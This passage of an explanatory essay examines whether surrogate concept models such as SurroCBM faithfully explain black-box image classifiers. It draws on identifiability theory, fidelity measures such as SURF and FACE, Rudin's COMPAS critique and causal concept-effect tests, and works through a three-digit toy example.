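Even together, the four tasks don't distinguish all the numbers. Both 115 and 151 are odd, with a left digit of 1, unequal last digits and a digit sum of 7. The numbers 015 and 051 also share all four answers, as do 515 and 551. The 27 numbers thus produce only 24 different sets of answers, and only the reconstruction error requires the code to separate the two numbers in each pair.

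A wrong set of factors can even have a sparser mask than the correct set. For example, a "step factor" could replace the factor for D2. It counts the steps from the right digit to the middle one in the cycle from 0 to 5 to 1 and back to 0, so it is 0 for 155, 1 for 115 and 2 for 151. If all 27 numbers are equally common, the step factor is independent of D1 and D3, so the total correlation is still zero. The decoder can compute the middle digit from the step factor and D3. But the equality task now needs one factor instead of two, so the mask has six ones instead of seven.

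Varying the step factor changes only the middle digit, so a person could easily mistake this factor for D2. Comparing several rows would reveal the error, because the order of the middle digits would depend on the right digit, and varying the factor for D3 would change both digits.

Pan and colleagues' model did not learn this code. Its mask keeps two factors for equality, and *z*₁ changes only the right digit. The noise in the VAE's codes may have helped prevent this, because with a step factor, an error in D3 would spoil two digits of the reconstruction instead of one.

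Leemann and colleagues prove that factors can be recovered, even if they depend on one another, when each changes a separate set of pixels. Their proof assumes that the encoder preserves the factors up to linear mixing and ignores other changes to the image. The three digits occupy different parts of the picture, so another safeguard is to check whether each traversal changes only one part. This check doesn't work for slant, which affects all three digits.

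### When sparse tasks identify the factors

SurroCBM meets only some of the conditions in the theorem by Lachapelle and colleagues:

| Condition | Three-digit example |
|---|---|
| The features vary in enough directions | Met for the digits |
| A linear predictor maps the features to each answer | Not met, because SurroCBM uses trees |
| For each feature, the tasks that don't use it together use all the others | Met for D1 and D2 but not for D3 |
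| Tasks that use the same features weight them in many different ways | Not met, because there is only one task for each set of digits |
| The predictors use no more features than necessary | Encouraged by the mask penalty but not guaranteed |

These entries concern only the three digits. The theorem does not cover the three remaining factors, which no task uses.

The step factor is possible because the third condition fails for D3. Lachapelle and colleagues show that this condition is likely to hold when there are many varied tasks. If each task used each of *m* features with probability *p*, independently, the chance of failure after *T* tasks would be at most

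$$m(m-1)\big(1-p(1-p)\big)^T$$

With three features and *p* = 1/2, it takes 17 tasks to bring this limit below 5%.

The fourth condition also matters. Lachapelle and colleagues give an example with three tasks, each of which adds a different pair of three features. They construct three mixtures of all three features, and each task still needs only two of the mixtures, so a sparsity penalty could not distinguish the mixtures from the true features. The rotation to *u* and *v* has a similar effect. After the rotation, the equality rule needs only *v*, because it depends only on the difference between *z*₅ and *z*₁, while parity needs both *u* and *v*. The mask has seven ones before and after the rotation.

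Unlike the total correlation penalty, the theorem allows features that depend on one another. In a test on images of 3D shapes, Lachapelle and colleagues' method still separated the features when they were strongly correlated, whereas a method that assumes independence did much worse. SurroCBM combines sparse tasks with an independence penalty, so it may lose this advantage when concepts are not independent, which is the case Tran and colleagues raise in their objection.

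### Newer results on learning concepts from labels

A single classifier provides weak supervision. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) analyses what a network must learn about the factors behind its inputs to classify them. It assumes that the class probabilities are the softmax of a linear function of the factors. Under this assumption, the best encoder recovers the factors only up to linear mixing. The number of directions it recovers equals the rank of the weight matrix, which is at most one for two classes and at most nine for ten.

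Under these assumptions, the parity classifier alone would determine one direction in the code and leave the rest unconstrained. Zhou and Klindt can recover individual factors by adding constraints, such as non-negative activations and a penalty on their size. SurroCBM's factors can be negative, so that result does not apply to them.

*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato et al., 2025) studies models that, like SurroCBM, learn both the concepts and the rule that combines them. It counts the "joint reasoning shortcuts", in which wrong concepts, a wrong rule or both still give the right label for every training input. Predicting the sum of two digits allows none, but predicting whether the sum is odd allows about 100,000, even when the digits only run from 0 to 4.

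Their experiments showed the same contrast. On the sum task, a concept bottleneck trained without concept labels scored 0.99 out of 1 for recovering the digits. On the parity of the sum, several models scored 0.99 for predicting the labels, but none scored above 0.49 for recovering the digits. Adding a reconstruction penalty did not improve the concepts. This is discouraging for SurroCBM, which relies on reconstruction to determine what the classifiers do not.

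The good result for sums may not carry over to SurroCBM either. Bortolotti and colleagues passed each digit through the network separately, so a concept could not mix two digits, whereas SurroCBM encodes the whole picture at once. Bortolotti and colleagues recommend training on several tasks that share concepts, as SurroCBM does, but warn that enough varied tasks can be hard to find.

*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) reaches a more favourable result without assuming linearity. If classes differ enough in the concepts they involve, comparing them identifies those concepts. When only some concepts meet the conditions, the guarantee still covers those. One could treat each answer of a black-box classifier as a class, but the result also assumes that concepts are independent within each class. Parity meets this assumption, since among odd numbers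 the right digit is still independent of the others. Equality does not, because whenever the last two digits are equal, each determines the other. The sum has the same problem. The result also assumes smooth distributions, which digits do not have. At best, then, it supports the factors for D1 and D3 but not the one for D2.

*Beyond the Black Box* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) identifies individual concepts in image generators without class labels, by assuming that there are few direct connections between the concepts. The result concerns how a generator composes images, so it would not show which of those concepts a separate classifier uses.

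### Mutual information between concepts and tasks

Pan and colleagues tested whether the classifiers had influenced the factors. They calculated the mutual information between each factor and each task, for SurroCBM and for a VAE trained with the total correlation penalty but without the tasks. They report that SurroCBM's factors carried more information about the tasks.

This is evidence that the classifiers did shape the factors. It is weaker evidence that the factors are the right ones, because the fidelity loss directly rewards information about the answers. The scores that perfect digit factors would get, in bits, show the problem (assuming accurate classifiers and 27 equally common numbers):

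| Factor | Left-digit | Parity | Equality | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 1.58 | 0 | 0 | 0.62 |
| D2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.62 |
| D3 | 0 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Steps from D3 to D2 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.31 |

On the equality task, the correct factors both score zero, while the misleading step factor gets the highest possible score. A rise in mutual information could therefore mean that a factor has started to duplicate the classifier's answer.

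A more direct test would be to change one factor, decode the image and query the classifier again. Changing the right digit from 1 to 0 should change the parity classifier's answer, but changing the slant should not. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues ran a test like this, but Pan and colleagues do not report one.

### The number of factors, the decoder and the data

Pan and colleagues set the number of factors to six by hand. With too few, a factor would have to represent several properties. Zhou and Klindt prove that an encoder with fewer dimensions than the classes require generally has to distort the factors nonlinearly. Low fidelity would be some evidence of too few factors. Too many are harder to detect, because a spare factor could duplicate a classifier's answer without lowering fidelity.

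A property that the decoder cannot reproduce cannot become a concept, even if the encoder detects it. If the classifier relies on a small mark in the corner of the image, the fidelity loss could train the encoder to record the mark in one factor. But if the decoder leaves the mark out, traversing that factor will show either no change or a change in another property the factor encodes. A person would then leave the factor unnamed or give it the wrong name.

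The factors also depend on the images used for the explanation. Suppose an outsider had only images in which the last two digits match. One factor could then represent both digits, and the surrogate would attribute parity to "the last two digits", although the classifier might use only the last one. The full data set would produce a different explanation of the same classifier.

Leemann and colleagues describe a similar risk with photographs. An image classifier mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern, apparently because most pictures of jack-o'-lanterns have dark backgrounds. An explanation can reveal the cause only if it has a concept for darkness that is separate from the pumpkin. If every dark image in the explanation data showed a jack-o'-lantern and every bright one did not, training would do little to make a model separate the two. Leemann and colleagues cite evidence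 that current methods for separating factors fail even when only two properties are correlated.

Combinations missing from the training data can also hide a wrong rule. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a concept bottleneck to predict whether the sum of two digits was odd, leaving out all pairs with an even digit followed by an odd one. The model scored 0.99 on the kinds of pairs included in training and 0.01 on those left out. SurroCBM could in principle generate the missing combinations and have the classifier label them. But its decoder can generate them only if the factors already separate the properties, and the incomplete data may have kept the factors from doing so.

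## Whether a surrogate that agrees with the classifier explains it

Even if each latent factor stands for one digit, the surrogate may not use the digits the way the classifier does. Pan and colleagues write that an explanation becomes more trustworthy as the surrogate's output gets closer to the classifier's. Bastani and colleagues make the stronger claim that a tree "mirrors the computation" of the black box as long as the approximation is good, which they judge by its fidelity.

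In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects that two models can make nearly identical predictions from completely different features. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Because race is correlated with both, a surrogate could use race and still match most of the predictions, and a defendant who relied on it for an explanation would wrongly conclude that race was the reason.

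Rudin suspects that something like this happened with COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use for bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the tool's output, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may depend on race only through age and criminal history, but its formula is secret, so this is uncertain too. She would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, and would replace the black box with a readable model, which someone who can only query the classifier can't do.

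Rudin also points out that a surrogate with 90% agreement gives a wrong explanation a tenth of the time. Higher fidelity would solve that problem, but not the problem with race.

### A shape rule and a colour rule

Suppose that in some country every stop sign is a red octagon and every parking sign is a blue square. A classifier distinguishes them by shape, and its surrogate distinguishes them by colour:

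| Sign | Found in photographs | Classifier (shape) | Surrogate (colour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red octagon | Yes | Stop | Stop |
| Blue square | Yes | Parking | Parking |
| Blue octagon | No | Stop | Parking |
| Red square | No | Parking | Stop |

The surrogate has 100% fidelity on photographs, and collecting more photographs would not reveal the mistake. If 1% of photographs showed one of the unusual signs, fidelity would still be 99%.

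Self-generated samples would expose the difference only if the decoder could change colour and shape separately. A VAE trained on these photographs would probably use one factor for both, because they always change together.

### Scoring the explanation that people see

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, examine methods that find concepts in a classifier's activations without labels and present a few of them, each with an importance score. Testing whether such an explanation is faithful requires a rule that turns the concepts back into an output to compare with the classifier's. Kumar and Ahuja argue that earlier tests overstated faithfulness because their rules were too complex.

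The test for a method called ICE rebuilds the activations from the concepts and passes them through the classifier's final layer. The test for another method, ConceptSHAP, trains a small network with about a million weights to rebuild them. No reader could do these calculations mentally, so a good test result is weak evidence of what a reader can learn from the concepts. Neither test uses the importance scores, so errors in those scores would go undetected.

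Other researchers use deletion tests, which remove the most important concepts and measure how far the classifier's accuracy falls. It is unclear how to remove a concept, because greying out pixels or setting a value to zero may leave part of it in place or damage others. A classifier may also behave differently on unnatural inputs than on real ones.

Kumar and Ahuja's own measure, SURF, combines the concepts in a simple sum:

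$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, c_{i,k}(x)$$

Here *c*ᵢₖ(*x*) is the strength of concept *k* for class *i* in image *x*, αᵢₖ is the importance of that concept, and *ŷ*ᵢ is the resulting class score. The rule has no weights to train. It has the same form as a network's final layer, apart from a constant, so a perfect explanation of that layer would have no error.

SURF compares the surrogate's class scores and class probabilities with the classifier's. The error in the probabilities is half the sum of the absolute differences. If the classifier gives three classes 70%, 20% and 10%, and the surrogate gives them 60%, 10% and 30%, the error is 0.2. Both choose the first class, but the surrogate has shifted a fifth of the total probability to the third.

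To check the measures themselves, Kumar and Ahuja took a classifier of 101 kinds of object and used its own final-layer weights as a perfect explanation. They then replaced parts of this explanation with random numbers, which should make the error larger. The table gives the error in the probabilities:

| Explanation | ICE's test | ConceptSHAP's test | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own weights | 0.000 | 0.865 | 0.000 |
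| Same concepts, random importance | 0.000 | 0.865 | 0.862 |
| Random concepts and importance | 0.882 | 0.125 | 0.883 |

ICE's test gives the same result whether the importance scores are perfect or random. ConceptSHAP's test gives random concepts a much better result than the classifier's own weights. Only SURF's error rises at both steps.

With random importance scores, SURF's rule still chose the same class as the classifier for 97.5% of images, even though 86% of the probability was misplaced. Measuring fidelity only by the chosen class can therefore miss large errors.

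Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven methods, each with five concepts per class:

| Method | Same class as the classifier | Error in the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 |

On a second task, predicting facial attributes, only three of the six methods did much better than chance. On a third, estimating a person's age, predictions from the sparse autoencoder's concepts differed from the network's by 3.67 years on average. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily with more concepts.

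The ranking depends partly on SURF's use of importance scores as weights in a sum. ICE and CRAFT compute these scores to measure how sensitive the output is to each concept. For MCD and HU-MCD, Kumar and Ahuja derived them from the classifier's own weights, which suits a weighted sum. Some of the error for ICE and CRAFT may therefore come from how SURF uses their scores and not from their concepts.

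### Random concepts that predict well

Schmalwasser and colleagues study post-hoc concept bottlenecks, in which one layer turns a network's activations into concept scores and a second predicts the class from those scores. To test whether accurate predictions require meaningful concepts, they gave the first layer random weights, froze it and trained only the second.

Accuracy approached that of the network without a bottleneck as the number of random concepts grew. Bottlenecks with concepts from the usual sources did only slightly better than bottlenecks of the same size with random concepts. The result held for birds, two collections of small photographs and synthetic shapes.

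This happens because random concepts can preserve all the information in the activations. Suppose a network has 1,000 activations, but they vary in only two independent ways, *z*₁ and *z*₂. Two random concepts might be *c*₁ = 2*z*₁ + *z*₂ and *c*₂ = *z*₁ − *z*₂. Neither has a meaning, but *z*₁ = (*c*₁ + *c*₂)/3 and *z*₂ = (*c*₁ − 2*c*₂)/3, so the second layer can recover the activations and make the original prediction. In general, if the activations lie in an *m*-dimensional flat subspace, *m* random concepts are almost certain to be enough. If they lie on a curved surface, the number needed also depends on the curvature, but it grows only logarithmically with the number of activations.

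Schmalwasser and colleagues call a bottleneck faithful if its concept scores match the true concepts. This differs from asking whether an explanation reflects a classifier's reasons, but a bottleneck that confuses "striped" with "red" can't give a correct explanation in either sense. They measured it on synthetic images of coloured and textured shapes, for which the true concepts are known. As a check, they also replaced the trained second layer with the correct rule for turning concepts into classes:

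| Source of the concepts | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained layer | Class accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of image | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

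The trained layer was almost always right, even when the concepts were wrong. Only the correct rule exposed the errors.

The second row shows the effect of learning concepts from different images. Schmalwasser and colleagues estimated the size of the shift between two image sets with the discriminator from the domain-adaptation bound. Across pairs of image sets, the estimate correlated above 0.9 with the actual loss of concept accuracy. The estimate needs no concept labels for the images under study.

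The last three rows use labels from vision-language models. What matters here is whether the labelling errors follow a pattern. For an activation *f*ⱼ(*x*), the errors do no harm if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde{c}(x) - c^*(x))\, f_j(x)\big] = 0$$

where *c̃* is the label used in training and *c*\* is the true one. Random errors cancel out in this average, which is why 25% of them did little damage. If a model reports "boat" whenever it sees water, the errors are correlated with the activations for water, and the bottleneck learns to detect water instead of boats.

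The size of this correlation did not predict the damage well. It averaged 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, yet Grounding DINO's concepts gave by far the worst result with the correct rule. Grounding DINO often missed concepts that were present, and its concept accuracy was probably high only because most concepts are absent from any given image.

### What applies to a surrogate with its own encoder

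SURF currently works only on a classifier's final layer, so it requires activations, as does checking label errors against them. SurroCBM also trains without concept labels, so it can't learn from wrong ones, although a person may later give a factor the wrong name.

SURF's method of comparing probabilities does apply here if the classifier returns probabilities. Pan and colleagues report one accuracy score per task, which can't show whether the surrogate is as confident as the classifier.

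The concern about complex rules applies only in part. SurroCBM's score comes from the same tree that the reader sees, so no hidden network processes the concepts afterward. But the encoder that produces the concepts is an unreadable neural network. It could do most of the classification itself, for instance by storing in one factor whether two digits match. SURF's simple sum would also fail on the equality task, as would any sum of separate contributions.

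The result with random concepts calls for caution about SurroCBM too. Its six factors must retain enough information to rebuild the image, and mixing them at random would lose none of that information. A large enough tree could undo the mixing and reach the same fidelity. Keeping each tree small and limiting it to a few factors guards against this.

One could test this protection by replacing the six factors with six random mixtures of them and fitting a new mask and new trees, with the same size limits. On average, a random mixture shares only a sixth of its variance with any one factor, so a parity tree that uses one mixture should do much worse than one that uses the factor for the right digit. If fidelity hardly fell, the original score would be no evidence that the factors are meaningful. The test can reuse the classifier's recorded answers, so it needs no new queries.

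An encoder may also misread images that differ from its training data, such as digits in a different handwriting.

### Building agreement into the concepts

Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, try to make concepts more faithful by rewarding agreement with the classifier while the concepts are being learned. They start from a table *A* of activations, with one row per image, and approximate it by *UW*ᵀ. *W* holds the concepts and *U* their strength in each image, and neither may contain negative numbers. FACE minimises

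$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A - UW^T\rVert^2 + \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(p(A)\,\|\,p(UW^T)\big)$$

where *p* gives the class probabilities that the classifier's final layers compute from the activations. ICE and CRAFT use only the first term. That term can be small while the predictions change a lot, because the final layer may amplify small differences. For photographs of trains that the classifier had labelled correctly, only 40% kept the correct label when CRAFT's approximation replaced the activations. With FACE's approximation, all of them did.

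FACE had the lowest divergence from the classifier's predictions on all three data sets and both networks. On ImageNet, the improvement over CRAFT was small for one network, from 0.240 to 0.220, and larger for the other, from 0.400 to 0.221. FACE also did better on deletion tests, scoring 0.891 against 0.752 for CRAFT with the first network, but Kumar and Ahuja consider these tests unreliable. Bhusal and colleagues did not test whether people understand the concepts.

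FACE needs the classifier's activations and final layers, while SurroCBM's fidelity loss applies the same idea using only the classifier's predictions. If red and octagonal always occur together in the road signs, neither method can show whether the classifier uses colour or shape. A single concept that combines the two reproduces both the activations and the predictions exactly, so the extra term is zero. FACE would present "red octagon" as the concept even if the final layers used only the shape.

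### Predicting the classifier from its explanation

Another test of an explanation is whether it helps someone predict what the classifier will do. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) run this test in *ConSim* with a language model in place of a person. The language model reads the important concepts for each class and a description of the task. In some versions it also sees examples of the classifier's answers. It then predicts the classifier's answers for new texts, without explanations for those texts.

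Concepts from non-negative matrix factorisation, which FACE extends, ranked first over 24,560 settings with GPT-4o-mini. Concepts from two standard techniques, principal component analysis and singular value decomposition, ranked below giving no explanation. Two Gemini models produced similar rankings on a smaller set of tests.

When the classes had their real names, explanations made no clear difference. GPT-4o-mini could guess that a text described a surgeon without knowing anything about the classifier. Explanations clearly helped only when labels such as "Class_0" replaced the names. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof people would rank the methods the same way. They tested only text classifiers.

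A similar test of SurroCBM would show readers the mask, the tree and some latent traversals, then ask them to predict the classifier's answer for a new image. The answers "equal" and "unequal" would need neutral names, or readers could solve the task without the explanation. Even then, a reader who had learned that red means "stop" would correctly predict the classifier's answer for every photograph of a road sign, and the test would reveal that the reason was wrong only if it included a blue octagon.

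### Changing one concept at a time

The most direct test for SurroCBM is to change one concept in a generated image and compare the change that the surrogate predicts with the change in the classifier's answer. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' test of replacing factors with random values is similar, but it has no surrogate prediction to compare with. The steps are:

1. Draw a code *z* and decode it into an image *g*(*z*).
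2. Change factor *j*, keep the others fixed, and decode the new code *z*′.
3. Query the classifier *f* on both images and record how its answer changes.
4. Pass both codes through the mask and the tree, written together as *h*, and record how the surrogate's answer changes.
5. Average the difference between the two changes over many codes:

$$G_j = \mathbb{E}_z\Big|\big[f(g(z')) - f(g(z))\big] - \big[h(z') - h(z)\big]\Big|$$

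With 500 starting codes and six factors, this takes 3,500 queries per task. One can also pass the images through the encoder first. If this makes the gap much larger, the encoder is inaccurate on its own decoder's images.

Suppose the decoder can change a road sign's colour without changing anything else. The surrogate predicts that a red octagon will no longer be labelled a stop sign when it turns blue, but the classifier's label stays the same. The gap is 1, even though fidelity on photographs is 100%.

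Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, developed a closely related measure. Their causal concept effect is the average causal effect of a concept *C* on the classifier's output:

$$\text{CaCE}(C,f) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\mid do(C=1)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\mid do(C=0)\big]$$

They tested it on pictures of red or green bars, with classifiers that had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In one data set, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. The classifier learned to ignore colour, so colour's true effect on its output was zero, but TCAV gave colour the highest possible score. When 99% of the horizontal bars and only 1% of the vertical ones were red, the classifier relied partly on colour, and the true effect was 0.58. Comparing its average output for red and green bars gave an estimate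 of 1.00.

When the true effect can't be measured, Goyal and colleagues estimate it with a VAE that receives the concept and the class as labels. Decoding random codes with each colour in turn gave an estimate of 0.59 for the bars, very close to the true effect. Encoding a real picture and decoding it with the other colour gave only 0.30. This second procedure compares a real image with a generated one, so reconstruction errors may affect the result. Comparing two decoded images is therefore safer for the test of SurroCBM.

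Goyal and colleagues also propose two controls. Changing the class itself should have a large effect, and changing an irrelevant dummy concept should have almost none. In SurroCBM, the factors that the mask excludes can serve as the irrelevant concepts.

An average effect is not enough for the equality task because opposite changes cancel out, as in Janzing and colleagues' two-switch example. If the three digits are equally common, changing the middle digit from 1 to 5 has a causal concept effect of zero, and a surrogate that ignored the middle digit would also have an effect of zero. *G*ⱼ compares the changes image by image, so that surrogate would have a gap of 2/3.

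### What the test still misses

A surrogate that agrees with the classifier on every generated image also responds to every change in a factor as the classifier does, so it passes this test automatically. If the two agree on 95% of the starting images and 95% of the changed ones, they can disagree about at most 10% of the changes. The test therefore finds new problems mainly when a change produces combinations that were rare in training, such as blue octagons. If the decoder has only one factor for colour and shape together, it can't produce a blue octagon. The surrogate and the classifier will then respond to the change in the same way, and a person may still name the factor "colour" even though it also changes shape. The test also misses anything the decoder leaves out of its images.

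Changing one factor at a time can miss a concept when another concept alone produces the same label. If a classifier labels anything red or octagonal "stop", turning a red octagon blue doesn't change the label, and neither does making it square. Colour matters only when the sign is square, so the test has to vary the starting images or change two factors at once.

Finally, the test compares answers, not the steps that lead to them. A classifier that compares the last two digits and one that has memorised the pairs 00, 11 and 55 give the same answers for all 27 numbers. SurroCBM's decoder was trained only on these three digits, so it can't be used to tell the two classifiers apart. Someone could still paste together a picture of 177 and give it to the classifier. One that compares digits should answer "equal", but there is no reason to expect that answer from one that memorised the pairs.
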